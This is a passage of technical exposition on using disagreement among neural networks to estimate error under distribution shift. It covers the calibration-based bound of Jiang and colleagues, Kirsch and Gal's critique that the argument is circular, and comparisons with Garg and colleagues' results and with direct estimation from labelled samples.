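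In a two-class problem, if 80% of the networks vote for class 1 on each input in some set, two randomly chosen networks disagree on these inputs with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If the votes are calibrated, class 1 is correct for 80% of the inputs, and 20% of the networks get those wrong. Class 2 is correct for the other 20%, and 80% of the networks get those wrong. The average error is then $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, the same as the disagreement rate. If a shift lowers the frequency of class 1 among these inputs to 60% but leaves the votes unchanged, the error rises to 0.44 while the disagreement rate stays at 0.32.

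It is sufficient for the votes to be calibrated after pooling all the classes, which is a weaker condition. Jiang and colleagues prove that the difference between expected disagreement and expected error can't exceed the calibration error of the pooled votes. The bound is loose; for the CIFAR-10 networks above, the difference was 0.030 and the calibration error was 0.098.

They also tested shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. They describe these results as preliminary.

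Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The condition must hold on the target data, and checking it takes the labels that the method is supposed to do without. They also simplify the theory to a comparison of two averages:

$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k v_k(x)^2\Bigr], \qquad \text{error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[v_y(x)\bigr]$$

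Disagreement is thus the error rate we would expect if the votes were the true label probabilities. Like average confidence, it contains no information about the target labels.

Kirsch and Gal tested the condition with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. Calibration error rose as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was higher overall on CINIC-10. The bound was therefore weakest where an estimate of error would be most useful. However, the difference between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement can therefore estimate error better than the theory explains.

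In Garg and colleagues' tests, accuracy estimates based on disagreement between two networks were off by 6.2 percentage points on natural ImageNet shifts, 17.9 on Amazon reviews and 23.5 on new animal subtypes. Mistakes that both networks make push the estimate too high, because the networks agree on them.

Kirsch and Gal point out that a developer who has target labels might as well use them to measure the error directly. Relatively few labels are enough. If a network's accuracy is 75%, a random sample of 100 labelled target inputs gives an estimate with an average error of about 3.5 percentage points. This error doesn't depend on the kind of shift. It is similar to ATC's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and much smaller than ATC's error on new animal subtypes.
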